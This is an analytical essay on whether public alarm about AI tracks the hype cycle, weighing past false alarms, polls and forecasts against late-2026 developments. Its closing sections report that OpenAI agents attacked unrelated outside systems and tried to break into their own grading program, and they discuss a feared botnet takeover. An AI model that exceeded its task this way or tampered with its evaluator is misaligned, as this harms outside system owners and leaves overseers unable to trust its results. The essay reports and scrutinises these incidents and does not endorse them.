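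Chauvet published his paper in October 2018, when critics were saying that neural networks faced fundamental obstacles. Before ChatGPT's release, Cross reported in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* (The Economist) that many people felt AI had failed to deliver. But no AI winter followed. Generative AI joined Gartner's chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024), and ChatGPT appeared two years later. The critics may have been right about some obstacles, but these did not stop progress as the hype cycle implied they would.

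### Thirty years of the New York Times

The curve described so far tracks hope and disappointment. Testing whether alarm moves with them requires a long record that counts alarm separately. Fast and Horvitz (2017) built one in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, using more than 3 million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016.

The researchers picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated on five-point scales how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked any specific hopes or fears it expressed. The researchers dropped the irrelevant paragraphs, grouped the rest by article, and calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each hope or fear.

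Coverage of AI fell from 1987 to a low in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about AI's effect on jobs also grew sharply in the later years, while hope that AI would improve work became less common.

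Complaints about lack of progress followed a different course and peaked in 1988, at the start of the winter. An investor's disappointment that machines can do too little is almost the opposite kind of pessimism from a citizen's fear that they may do too much. Gartner's trough is one of disappointment, so a technology could enter it while public alarm was falling because people no longer believed the machines were powerful.

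The tripling comes from a small number of cases. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. The researchers counted a fear as present if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two marks would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases. The rule is reasonable for studying a trend, but a few misread articles could noticeably change the figure for a quiet year.

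Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts. They found a similar rise in fear of losing control between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper. The posts don't go back far enough to check the comparison with the 1980s.

The study covers only the end of the expert-systems boom, so it can't show whether people were more afraid at the boom's height. For earlier years the researchers had only short abstracts of Times articles. Just 40 of these mentioned AI between 1956 and 1986, the first in 1977, after the perceptron's rise and fall. The Conversation describes the 1958 Times story on the perceptron, which reported a forecast of conscious, self-reproducing machines, as brief and buried deep in the paper.

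The growth in coverage after 2009 followed a front-page story about computer scientists who had met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the long-term future of AI. The Times described them as "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances and reported that they were debating limits on research. Horvitz, who helped write the report of that meeting, later measured the public worry that he and his colleagues had helped to start.

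### What polls can add

Newspaper coverage is only an indirect measure of public opinion. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. The most common view was that AI could be good or bad for society, depending on what happens. They also reviewed earlier polls, and in most of these respondents were fairly hopeful. In a 2018 American survey, 76% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. In a 2017 survey across three continents, 61% expected automation and AI to make society better and 22% expected them to make it worse.

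Pollsters got a less hopeful result in 2019, when 41% of respondents said AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years and 30% said it would mostly harm them. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether opinion darkened in those two years. A graph that joined such polls could show a wave of alarm that never happened. To measure a real change, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question over many years.

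Public hostility was easy to see by 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests in India, Britain and France, students who booed any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies, and activists who threw balloons of acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. New York State and Thailand, among others, had temporarily halted data centre construction, and recent polls showed that most Americans opposed building more. These polls can't be compared with those of 2019, because a person may welcome AI in medicine and still not want a data centre nearby.

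### Moral panic

Moral panic is another explanation for why public fears come and go. Luccioni and LaCroix summarise the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of how such panics unfold. The press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, and public figures condemn it as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer warnings and remedies, and the authorities respond with punishments, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. Blame usually falls on a marginal group, whose members become "folk devils", while the problems that made people anxious remain.

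They think alarm about AI differs from a moral panic in two ways. The people leading it include the heads and chief scientists of AI companies, whereas outsiders usually lead a moral panic. Its target is an imagined, all-powerful version of commercial software rather than a group of people. They attribute the first difference to the companies' interest in making their products seem powerful. That can't fully explain it, because the scientists who met at Asilomar were raising similar worries more than a decade before ChatGPT.

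A more basic objection is that anyone who uses the label has already decided that the fear is excessive. We can judge that only if we know how large the harm is. We can often find that out for past events, but when the harm is a forecast, the two sides are disagreeing about its size.

Cohen's stages can't show whether an alarm is justified, because a real danger may produce much the same sequence. Uber's self-driving car drew headlines, official criticism and a suspension of its tests after a single death in Tempe, and it really was dangerous. A small event involving Facebook's chatbots also drew alarming headlines, but the danger was invented, and someone had to examine the machines to tell the two cases apart.

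Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that "AI" does not name a single kind of thing. They point out that protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. If they are right, alarm about AI is not one panic, and each fear should be judged separately. Luccioni and LaCroix accept that data centres have severely strained local power grids and water supplies, so they do not dispute that at least one of the fears on those posters has a basis.

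### The earlier cases on the curve

| Case | Expectations | Alarm | Fit with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | High in 1958, low after 1969 | The Times did not treat it as major news | Neural networks boomed again in the 1980s and 2010s, so there were several peaks |
| ELIZA | Hopes of cheap therapy | Came largely from its inventor, and returned with companion chatbots | No clear trough, because people went on becoming attached to chatbots |
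| Expert systems | High in the early 1980s, low after 1987 | Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988 | Good as far as the trough, after which researchers turned to programs that learn from data |
| Eugene Goostman | A burst of news in 2014 | A warning about online fraud | Poor, because the excitement came years before the ability |
| Voice assistants | High when Siri and Alexa were launched | Grew in 2019, after reports that staff listened to recordings | Poor, because the alarm came when the devices were in ordinary use |
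| Self-driving cars | High until about 2017, low by 2022, then recovering | Followed crashes in 2018 and 2023 | Good for expectations, poor for alarm |
| Generative AI | Past its peak in 2024, according to Gartner | Much greater in 2026 than in 2024 | Alarm grew after the supposed peak |

Speech recognition, on which voice assistants such as Siri depend, appeared on Gartner's first hype cycle chart in 1995. Mullany remarked in Predictive Analytics World that the technology seemed almost finished then but took decades longer to mature.

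Self-driving cars come closest to following Gartner's curve. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* put them on the "slope of enlightenment", the stage of recovery after disillusionment, and noted that their use had grown in some places despite severe scepticism and the loss of some operating licences. Waymo's growth since then supports that placement. But Uber's program and Cruise did not recover, so a manager could not have relied on the curve to predict whether a particular program would survive.

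Alarm about self-driving cars depended more on events than on expectations. The Tempe crash happened when expectations were already starting to fall, and the Cruise crash happened while they were recovering. People became alarmed about voice assistants when reporters discovered what the companies were doing with the recordings, which could have happened at any stage of the hype cycle.

Generative AI fits the hype cycle worst. If Gartner was right that expectations peaked before August 2024, alarm has grown enormously while expectations fell, and if the peak is still to come, Gartner misplaced it. Gartner could instead treat the AI agents of 2026 as a separate technology with a new curve. That may be reasonable, but then the old curve did not predict the new alarm, and nobody knows where we are on the new curve.

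## What earlier false alarms can and cannot show

The hype cycle does not reliably predict when alarm about AI will fade, but we can still count how often earlier alarms proved right. People who expect the present alarm to come to nothing usually cite only a few famous failures. *The doomers were right* (2025) sets out their reasoning before answering it. The argument goes that people once predicted coffee shops would destroy the social order and television would destroy the ability to read, yet the world thrived, so anyone who now cries "halt" is on a path "lined with skulls of would be doomsayers". This is a fair account of the argument, since Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has compared fears of AI to fears of coffee.

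### Scoring the warnings

The table omits coffee and scores eleven warnings about AI on the four claims. "Late" means the ability came after the time the warner stated or implied. A dash means the warning did not include that claim.

| Warning | Ability | Date | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA: people will take intimate troubles to machines that can't be responsible for them | Right | – | Right | Undecided |
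| Eugene Goostman: programs that pass as people will defraud them | Right | Late | Undecided | – |
| Facebook's bots: programs with their own language are getting out of control | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Siri and Alexa: strangers will hear what people say at home | Right | Right | Right | Undecided |
| Tay: a chatbot has become hateful, and worse will follow | Wrong | – | Undecided | – |
| Duplex: programs will deceive people on the telephone | Right | Right | Undecided | Right |
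| GPT-2: machines will write fake news and spam on a large scale | Right | Late | Undecided | Undecided |
| Uber: companies are testing unready cars on public roads | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Robotaxis: many more people will die as the cars spread | Wrong | – | Wrong | – |
| Driverless vehicles: millions of drivers will lose their work | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | – |
| The trolley problem: cars will have to choose whom to kill | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong |

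Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA is missing because he feared for the program rather than for people.

The harm occurred in three cases, did not occur in three, and is still undecided in the other five. Several of these verdicts are open to challenge. A sceptic could mark the harm from ELIZA's successors as undecided, because nobody knows how often chatbots reinforce delusions. Someone more worried could say that GPT-2's harm occurred, since machine-written spam did arrive, and could say the same of Duplex if being fooled by a machine is itself a harm. The verdict on robotaxis depends on one company, whose cars have not yet driven far enough to settle the question of deaths. Tay's critics were wrong only if they meant "hateful" literally.

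The harm came in two to five of the eleven cases, depending on these choices. Some of the undecided warnings, such as OpenAI's about GPT-2, were still false alarms in the strict sense, because the time they implied has passed.

### The argument written out

The argument from past false alarms runs as follows:

1. People have often warned that a new technology would do serious harm.
2. In nearly all of these cases, the harm did not come.
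3. The present alarm about AI is a warning of the same kind.
4. So the harm that people now predict will very probably not come either.

People have often given such warnings, but the claim that the harm nearly always failed to come is false for the AI warnings in the table. A defender of the argument could use a longer list that includes famine, peak oil and coffee, but the result would then depend on which warnings they chose. Doctors' warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol were right, and they belong on a list of warnings about products as much as warnings about coffee do.

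The share of past warnings that came true depends on which past cases we compare with the present one, a difficulty statisticians call the reference class problem. The present alarm belongs to many classes. It is a warning about computers, and also a warning from builders about their own product, like Weizenbaum's about ELIZA and OpenAI's about GPT-2. Some versions predict human extinction, and every earlier prediction of that kind has failed.

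The right reference class depends on whether the earlier warnings failed because people overreacted or because the machines were weak. Counting the failures can't show which, so the third premise needs its own evidence.

### Too few cases, badly chosen

Suppose the sceptics were right and all eleven warnings were false. If a share r of such warnings is real and the cases are independent, the chance of eleven false ones in a row is (1 − r)¹¹, which falls to 5% when r is 0.24. So almost one such warning in four could still be real. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a hundred is real would take about 300 false alarms in a row. The eleven also aren't independent, since four of them are about self-driving cars.

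The cases are also not a fair sample. People retell the story of Facebook's bots because it is funny, but they are less likely to retell a dull story about a disaster that somebody prevented. Grace (2021) mentions the ozone layer, which a few scientists became worried about. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the idea that certain industrial gases were destroying ozone, and several countries then banned the gases. Someone who knows only that the predicted disaster never came could mistake the warning for a false alarm.

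Her example of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, is harder to classify. A few biologists became alarmed about some experiments, other scientists opposed them to the end, and the field held a conference on precautions at Asilomar. No disaster followed, which could mean that the precautions worked or that there was little danger.

A list that includes undated warnings such as Weizenbaum's is also biased, but in favor of the people who gave them. Events can prove such warnings right in any year but never wrong, so these people will look better over time.

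### What survivors can't see

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each build a machine with a 30% chance of destroying its makers. About 700 survive, and their historians find no record of a machine ever destroying a civilisation. If the chance were 1%, about 990 would survive, and their historians would find the same thing.

The philosopher John Leslie objected to reasoning of this kind with a story about a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Leslie is right that survival is some evidence of low risk, but it is weak evidence in the example of the two risks. A civilisation that began with even odds on them and then survived should move only to about 59 to 41 in favour of the lower one.

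ELIZA and Siri could not have destroyed civilisation, so our surviving them is no evidence that we would survive a machine that could. Smaller disasters, however, would leave survivors to report them, so their absence can be evidence. If a machine able to kill everyone would probably be preceded by weaker ones that killed thousands, the absence of such accidents is a reason for reassurance.

### Warnings about a rising danger

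A cautious person who doesn't know where the danger begins will warn too early. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor will be wrong every time until a dose causes harm, and by then the patient will have stopped listening.

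This could excuse any warner who is always wrong, unless we look at how confident the warnings were. Alexander gives an example about sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk that Russia will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the risk is zero. Someone begins with even odds on the two theories, and three new weapons bring no nuclear attack. The probability of the dangerous theory should then be

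0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 48.5%.

It would take about 55 uneventful deliveries to bring the probability of the dangerous theory down to a quarter. But if the risk under that theory were 50% per delivery, three would bring it down to 11%. People who said that disaster was likely should therefore lose credibility quickly when it doesn't happen, while those who gave it a small probability should lose very little.

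### What an alarm is worth

The same kind of calculation shows how much an alarm should change our minds. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 5% of new AI systems are seriously dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones. Suppose they also raise it about half of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a system is dangerous once the alarm has sounded:

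(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.520 ≈ 9%.

Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are dangerous and 45 of those set off an alarm, but so do 475 harmless ones. If people raise the alarm about only a tenth of the harmless systems, the result is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%.

Most alarms are false in both versions, but an alarm in the second is worth more than three times as much.

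To find out which version is closer to the truth, we need to count both the false alarms and the harmless systems that alarmed nobody, such as spelling checkers, route planners and spam filters. Nobody seems to keep a list of those systems. If five out of ten harmless products had caused alarm, the next alarm would be nearly worthless as evidence, but it would be very informative if the figure were five out of a thousand.

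A bad enough record of false alarms can make a new alarm worthless as evidence, but it can't make a system seem safer than it did before the alarm. If people raised the alarm about 90% of harmless systems, the same share as for dangerous ones, the probability that a system is dangerous would still be 5% after an alarm. A sceptic who wants to go below 5% has to show that the starting figure was too high. Past systems that did no harm could help show this if the new one resembles them.

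### When acting is worthwhile

Whether 9% is high depends on what is at stake. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L saves more than it costs, on average, when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L.

Suppose the precaution costs $10 million. If it would prevent a loss of $50 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 20%, so we should act at 32% but not at 9%. If the loss would be $1 billion, the threshold is 1%, and we should act at either probability. If the precaution works only half the time, the thresholds double to 40% and 2%. So two people who agree on the chance of harm can still disagree about what to do, because they differ about the size of the loss or whether the precaution works.

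The formula can be abused. If L is human extinction, a person can invent a one-in-a-billion disaster and demand enormous sacrifices to prevent it. The economist Tyler Cowen's position guards against this. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Cowen writes that all the possible outcomes of AI are distant. He argues that no one should be very impressed that catastrophe is one of them, so "we should take the plunge". Alexander puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 33%. He accepts that things will probably turn out well and that Cowen will then tease him, but he still thinks the argument is bad.

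Cowen is right that the possibility of catastrophe alone doesn't settle what to do. But not knowing the probability doesn't make it low, and advice to go ahead implies that it is below some threshold. Halting a useful technology also means losing its benefits, including any medicines it would have helped to discover, and these losses belong in C.

### The case for ignoring most alarms

Alexander defends caution again in his essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. He describes a security guard at a pillow shop who investigates every noise. It is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is now right 99.9% of the time, and his employer could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. A commentator who dismisses every warning about technology can build an excellent record in the same way.

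Zvi Mowshowitz defends the rock in *Rock is Strong*. He argues that a guard who never looks up is still useful, because robbers can see that the shop has one. His better case uses another of Alexander's characters, a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Over forty years she sees 160,000 patients, and he supposes that three die of something she missed, one of whom nobody could have saved. That leaves two preventable deaths, or one for every 80,000 patients. A more careful doctor might have prevented them, but only by sending many healthy people for tests and treating some for tumours that would never have hurt them.

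These figures are invented, so they don't measure the harm done by needless caution, but they illustrate how it arises. In the first version of the Bayes example, people would take precautions against more than 11 systems for every dangerous one they caught, compared with about three in the second. If each precaution delays a useful product by a year, that difference matters a great deal.

Mowshowitz accepts that some evidence calls for a response. His doctor would still react to a giant growth on a patient's nose, and his guard to the sound of things being smashed. He also thinks the dismissive commentator would do badly if anyone kept score, because a forecaster who gives every large change a probability near zero is penalized heavily when one happens. On this view, most warnings deserve a calm first response, followed by a look at what the system has done.

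False alarms may also teach people to ignore real ones. Grace collected social media posts from people sitting through fire alarms at an airport, a hospital and a subway station. One expected to sit through the alarm in a real fire too, because the one in their building went off so often. Grace herself fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last time she was hardly worried. These are anecdotes, and people who leave the building quietly are less likely to post about it. They make the effect plausible, but they don't show whether a failed warning about AI makes the public slower to heed the next one.

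### The record of AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will match humans have a poor reputation. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 of them. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that their forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older forecasts that had already failed.

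The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, May 2016) traced the mistake to how the researchers had built and read a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) explained that he had coded the data in one way and that a misunderstanding about its meaning had led to the false conclusion in the paper. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available.

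The correction removes one reason to think experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that their dates are accurate. When experts give dates that are decades apart, most of those dates must be wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also judged experts' timelines unreliable. It examined five well-known predictions, including Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and found that experts were generally overconfident.

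An honest forecaster could say every year that success is 20 years away and be reasonable each time. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains this with a 20-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 rolls, and you should still expect to need 20 more just before the roll that succeeds.

The defence works only for a while. If AI had had a 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year since 1966, it would have had a 95% chance of arriving within 60 years. Unless today's systems count, a forecaster who kept saying "20 years" should now suspect that the yearly chance was lower for most of that time.

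Later attempts surveyed many experts at once. Grace and her colleagues questioned 352 AI researchers in 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the researchers with foreseeing the AI revolution when nobody else did. But their distant dates depended heavily on the question. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance only after 121 years.

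Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the respondents were guessing. Another commenter on his essay thinks the order of the questions explains much of it. The second group had already given dates for several specific occupations, and may have felt they had to give a later date for the last question. Even if that's right, answers that shift by 77 years because of question order can't be precise.

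*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a forecasting tournament in which the median date for advanced AI was 2046 among about two dozen experts and 2060 among some thirty superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, which is too wide to give much support to anyone who is sure that advanced AI is near or far away.

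### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, argues in an essay that there will be no clear sign that it is time to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any mental task that a person can. If he is right, people cannot make up for such poor forecasts by waiting for a sign.

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did not report it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety.

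In his view, a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. AI has no such alarm. Each advance is open to argument, and experts who don't know how to build AGI will keep feeling that it is far off until shortly before somebody builds it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

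Wright's mistake shows that a leading expert can be far too pessimistic, but many people have called a technology distant and been right. Yudkowsky admits that such statements sound the same whether they turn out to be right or wrong. If so, experts' calm and excitement are equally weak evidence of how dangerous a technology is.

Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that fire alarms remove it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even with an alarm ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been unusually reluctant to leave. Grace is not sure why, though one account is that they wanted to pay their bills first.

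More importantly, she thinks people usually respond to danger without a single decisive signal. Someone asks whether the others smell something, someone else gets up to look, and concern builds. Concern about the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and climate change grew in roughly this way. She concludes that we should weigh the evidence as it comes in and correct for our wish to look calm.

The examples in the essay *Beyond fire alarms* show that people can act on ambiguous evidence, but not that they act in time. One reader replies that if natural alarms are rare for most dangers, this is bad news, because people then lack a reliable way to coordinate. The criticism is fair, especially for a danger that might cause harm soon after the first clear sign.

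The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should do when it sounds. People who write such a rule long before a fire don't look frightened, so embarrassment hardly affects them. She suggests, not very seriously, that sirens should sound in every building when GPT-7 arrives, until the authorities have checked that the situation is safe.

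It is hard to agree on what should trigger the alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists abilities that many people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving a car. Machines can now do all of these, but people never widely agreed on any one of them as the signal, and few treated them that way when they arrived. A trigger would be more likely to work if people agreed beforehand on how to measure it and what to do once a machine reached it.

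## The present alarm compared with the earlier ones

Anthropic's safety policy already included a trigger of this kind. The company reaches the threshold when AI helps to double the pace at which its models improve, and it planned to have certain precautions in place by then. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold. No developer in the earlier cases made a comparable announcement, but outsiders can see little of the evidence for this one.

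### From open letters to delayed training

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. In October 2025 the institute published another statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

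In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world, he writes, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

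Amodei has warned about AI for years and signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so his belief that AI is dangerous is weak evidence about the latest models. His call to slow down is stronger evidence, because he had thought slowing down was pointless for weaker models.

His rivals mostly agreed with him in public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt Amodei's first step, which is to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Musk endorsed the essay too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new abilities from the public instead. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

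The American government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. The White House drew up an accord with steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators, and it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, but he now also wants laws, including mandatory testing and "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

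### The features side by side

| | ELIZA | Facebook's bots | GPT-2 | Self-driving cars | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Its inventor | Newspapers | Its developer | Mostly outsiders | Developers, some of their staff, and outsiders |
| Evidence at the time | Conversations and an anecdote | A misreported experiment | Samples of text | Deaths and crash records | Test scores and incidents that did little damage |
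| What the system could do | Keep up one kind of conversation | Haggle over books, hats and balls | Continue a piece of text | Drive, in certain places | Much of the work people do on computers |
| Spread | A few institutions | Never became a product | Nine months from announcement to full release | A few thousand robotaxis after more than a decade | Hundreds of millions of users within three years |
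| Money | Research grants | Part of one company's research budget | $1 billion from Microsoft that year | About $100 billion by 2022 | More than $500 billion of new debt in 2026 |
| Acts against commercial interest | Weizenbaum had nothing to sell | None | OpenAI withheld the full model | Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways after they drove into construction zones | Companies delayed or paused training |

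The table shows that people who built earlier AI systems also warned about them. But Weizenbaum expected harm from people trusting a weak machine too much, while Amodei expects it from powerful machines.

The recorded harm from agents is small. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and that the economic damage was minimal. People who feared self-driving cars could point to a death after the crash in Tempe, but people who fear that agents will escape control have to infer what stronger agents might do from what these ones did. The deaths that parents blame on companion chatbots belong to a different alarm, about what chatbots say to vulnerable users.

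Present systems differ most from earlier ones in how many things they can do. Waymo's software can drive badly, but it can't be used for unrelated harms such as forgery. A language model that finds mistakes in computer code helps programmers fix them and attackers exploit them, so a developer can't easily sell the useful ability without the dangerous one. Companies can also deploy language models faster than robotaxis, because Waymo needs another vehicle for every few dozen extra passengers a day, while an AI company can switch millions of customers to a new model overnight.

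The Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's review *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion. Of that, $279 billion went to the technology giants that run the largest data centres, over two and a half times what they borrowed in 2025. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) named optimism about AI as the main reason share prices had risen in the year to September. None of this shows that the machines are dangerous, and investors were wrong about the timing of self-driving cars. But a company with large debts will find it harder to stop if its models do prove dangerous, and a collapse in confidence could hurt many people even if the machines themselves caused no harm.

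### What the tests measure

The optimists about self-driving cars relied on demonstrations, while people who think the present is different can cite several years of measurements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks and records how long each task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the best models could complete tasks that would take a person about an hour with a 50% success rate, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

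Tests have also become too easy for models faster than researchers can write new ones. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, tests whether a program can repair real faults in software. The best system solved 4.4% of its problems that year and 71.7% in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Such scores can overstate a model's ability, because its training data may have included similar problems or even the answers.

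Rodney Brooks had made a deeper objection in 2017, when he warned against mistaking performance for competence. If a person correctly labels a photograph of people playing frisbee, we assume they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. A program may produce the same label without any of this knowledge. Similarly, a model that passes a programming test may lack other abilities that a programmer with the same score would have.

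Success half the time is also a low standard. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and it completes one-hour tasks half the time. Its chance of finishing a task of t minutes is then 0.5^(t/60). For a 99% chance, the task can last no longer than

t = 60 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.87 minutes.

To be 99% reliable on one-hour tasks, the model would have to complete 69-hour tasks half the time. If the length of task it can complete half the time doubles every seven months, reaching 69 hours would take about three and a half years. Self-driving cars were late for a similar reason, as making them reliable took much longer than getting them to work some of the time.

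An attacker often doesn't need the reliability that an employer does. If each attempt to break into a computer system has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. Agents can make those attempts cheaply and in parallel. A model could therefore become dangerous well before it becomes reliable, so its failures at work are a poor reason to feel safe from misuse.

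### Agents that attacked outside systems

In Amodei's account, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Some gave up their own chances of success to help the group. He calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". The phrase suggests motives that nobody has shown they had, as "hateful" did when newspapers applied it to Tay, but the attacks did happen.

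The story about Facebook's chatbots became less alarming as reporters looked into it. In the present case, METR investigated what the agents had done, and OpenAI did not deny it. Treating the two stories as the same kind of panic ignores this clear difference.

One reply is that a single company ran a test carelessly, as Mhairi Aitken argued about tests of hacking ability. Amodei answers that similar, though less severe, incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. His answer weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, since competitors in a hurry may all be careless. However, if several well-funded companies can't reliably contain their agents, the danger remains even if people are at fault.

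Amodei worries that a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within six to twelve months, which means between March and September 2027. He thinks it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is more precise than most warnings about AI, but the word "capable" makes it hard to disprove. If September 2027 passes without such an attack, he can say that a swarm could have done it and that precautions or luck prevented it. Evaluators could test the claimed ability on an isolated copy of a network, but they would need to agree beforehand on what would count as a takeover.

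### Has AI doubled the pace of its own development?

Until November 2026, sceptics could answer talk of self-improving AI with Anthropic's own figures. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The company's filing and two reviews by METR have since made that answer outdated.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so the pace on this index has almost certainly risen, but part of it is below 2, so the doubling is less certain.

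Some other calculations show less acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.1, a year would bring only about 13 months of progress at the old pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

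METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In an experiment it published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

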